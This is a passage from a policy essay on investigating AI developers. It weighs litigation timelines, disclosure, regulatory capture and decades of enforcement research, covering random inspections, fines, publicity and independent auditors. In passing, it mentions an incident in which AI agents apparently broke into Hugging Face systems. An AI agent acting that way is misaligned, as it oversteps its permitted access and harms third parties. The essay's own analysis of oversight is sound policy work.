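By then the models will be long gone. GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case, was ChatGPT's standard model from May 2024 until August 2025, or 15 months. At that rate, a case lasting 59 months would outlive

59 ÷ 15 ≈ 4 generations of models.

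The pace of releases seems to have quickened since then. OpenAI went from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 between February and July 2026. A court can still penalise a company over a retired model, but an order about how that model behaves would be useless. Investigators would do better to focus on what changes more slowly, such as who can stop a test and what happens when an alarm goes off.

### What is different this time

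AI developers disclosed many of the incidents themselves. Meta's critics needed a leak to learn what its researchers had found, while the states suing OpenAI cite the company's own admissions about Hugging Face, as Bernard and Hendrix note. These disclosures weaken the case for treating OpenAI as a company that hides its failures, but have much less bearing on the case for finding out why the failures happened. The Fordham law professor Zephyr Teachout, quoted by the L.A. Times, says that police and prosecutors don't "shrug and move on" when they hear that nobody meant any harm. METR's president told senators that the government and the companies should tell the public more about such incidents, Krishnan reports.

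Some developers also ask for regulation, as other companies did before them. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) recalls that Zuckerberg told CNN in 2018 that the question was "what is the right regulation". He also conceded that a company of Facebook's size would cope with new rules better than a start-up. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran a cryptocurrency exchange, asked Congress to put digital assets under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The L.A. Times column attributes his preference to that agency being underfunded and overstretched. So a request for regulation neither strengthens nor weakens the case for investigating, though which regulator the company prefers is worth checking.

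Section 230 gives platforms broad immunity that probably doesn't extend to a chatbot's own words. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, call that immunity a mistake that lawmakers shouldn't repeat with AI. Without it, an investigator who finds wrongdoing by a chatbot maker is more likely to be able to act on it than one who investigates a platform, which strengthens the case for investigating. But victims can also sue more easily, so they depend less on officials. Ball thinks private suits have already pushed OpenAI into adding age detection and parental controls. OpenAI did announce parental controls about a week after the Raines sued, but it was also facing bad press and questions from state officials at the time, so the lawsuit may not have been the only cause.

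The worst harms that people fear have not happened, so there are no injuries to examine. Bommasani and colleagues reply that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm. But physicists could calculate that from a well-tested theory, and no comparable theory predicts what a more capable swarm of agents would do. The oil companies are a more useful comparison because their internal work projected climate damage well before most of it occurred. An investigator could likewise ask AI developers for their internal forecasts and test results. The lack of injuries makes penalties harder to justify, since they generally require proof of harm or likely harm. It also strengthens the case for fact-finding, because outsiders cannot easily act on a prediction that only insiders can check.

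Finally, governments buy AI and want their own country to lead in it. President Trump calls the technology vital to US national interests, according to CBS News. ITIF warns that regulating too early would seriously harm the country while it is losing ground to China. Officials who hold these views have a reason to investigate AI developers less thoroughly.

The same officials also have leverage they never had over Facebook. Reason reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after disputes over defence contracts, and that the label stopped defence contractors from using its products. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Private bargaining may be quick, but it produces no findings that anyone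 else can check, which strengthens the case for an investigator who doesn't answer to the president.

### Does scrutiny change companies?

The Digital Citizens Alliance, an advocacy group, asserts that technology companies treat billions of dollars in fines as a cost of doing business. Researchers have studied the effects of enforcement for decades, mostly on polluters, unsafe workplaces and companies that falsified their accounts.

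The difficulty in this research is that regulators choose whom to investigate. Suppose that 100 companies each have a 10% chance of a serious incident every year, purely through bad luck. Ten of them have one, and a regulator investigates those ten. The following year, the expected number of incidents among the ten is

10 × 0.1 = 1.

In this calculation, incidents at the investigated companies fall by 90% even though the investigations have no effect. If OpenAI doesn't have a second incident like the one involving Hugging Face in 2027, several investigators will probably claim the credit, and the calculation is a reason to be sceptical.

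Random selection solves the problem. California's workplace-safety regulator chose some sites for inspection at random, which let David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compare them with similar sites it had not inspected. In their 2012 study, injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected sites and the cost of injuries fell by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs. This is good evidence for routine inspection but weaker evidence for inquiries that follow a scandal, when the company is already cautious.

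Fines can also work. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found in 2005 that when a state fined one paper mill for water pollution, violations across the state's mills fell by about two-thirds over the next year. Most of the effect was on mills that hadn't been fined. Milder responses, such as warning letters, made no detectable difference. States may have become stricter in other ways at the same time, which could explain part of the fall. The mills knew that the regulator was measuring what they discharged, whereas an AI developer whose logs nobody else reads has less reason to think it will be fined.

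Whether a company loses more than its legal penalties seems to depend on whom it harmed. In 2008 Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin found that 585 companies accused by American regulators of misreporting their accounts lost more than seven times their legal penalties through damaged reputations. In 2005 Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly had found that companies involved in environmental violations lost only roughly the amount of their legal penalties. Investors stop trusting a company that lied to them, but people living downstream from a factory usually aren't its customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. Parents who fear for a teenager can cancel ChatGPT, but Hugging Face was in the position of the people downstream. Official penalties therefore matter more for agent break-ins than for harm to users.

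Publicity has a large effect on compliance. The federal workplace-safety agency used to issue press releases about penalties above a certain amount, so Johnson could compare cases just above the cut-off with nearly identical cases just below it. In a 2020 paper he estimated that one press release improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry as much as 210 inspections would. If that carries over even partly to AI, confidential inquiries like the FTC's would deter much less until the agency publishes something.

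The best evidence on outside auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. It is still a reason for caution about arrangements like the White House accord, under which an AI developer picks its own auditor.

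Much less is known about the monitors that American prosecutors and regulators impose on companies in settlements, because their reports are usually confidential. In 2017 an appeals court kept secret the monitor's report on HSBC, a bank that had admitted failing to stop money laundering.

Figures on repeat offenders are hard to interpret. In 2021 the US deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, said that 10% to 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled before. Very large companies have more employees who might break the law, and prosecutors watch known offenders more closely, so there would be some repeat settlements even if every settlement improved behaviour. The same doubt applies to the FTC's repeated cases against Facebook, since each order gave the agency more promises to check.

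None of these studies covers AI, and five frontier developers are too few for a proper trial. A regulator could still randomly choose which of a developer's internal tests to inspect each month. The developer couldn't prepare only for the tests it expected the regulator to check, and after a year or two the regulator could compare the inspected tests with the rest.
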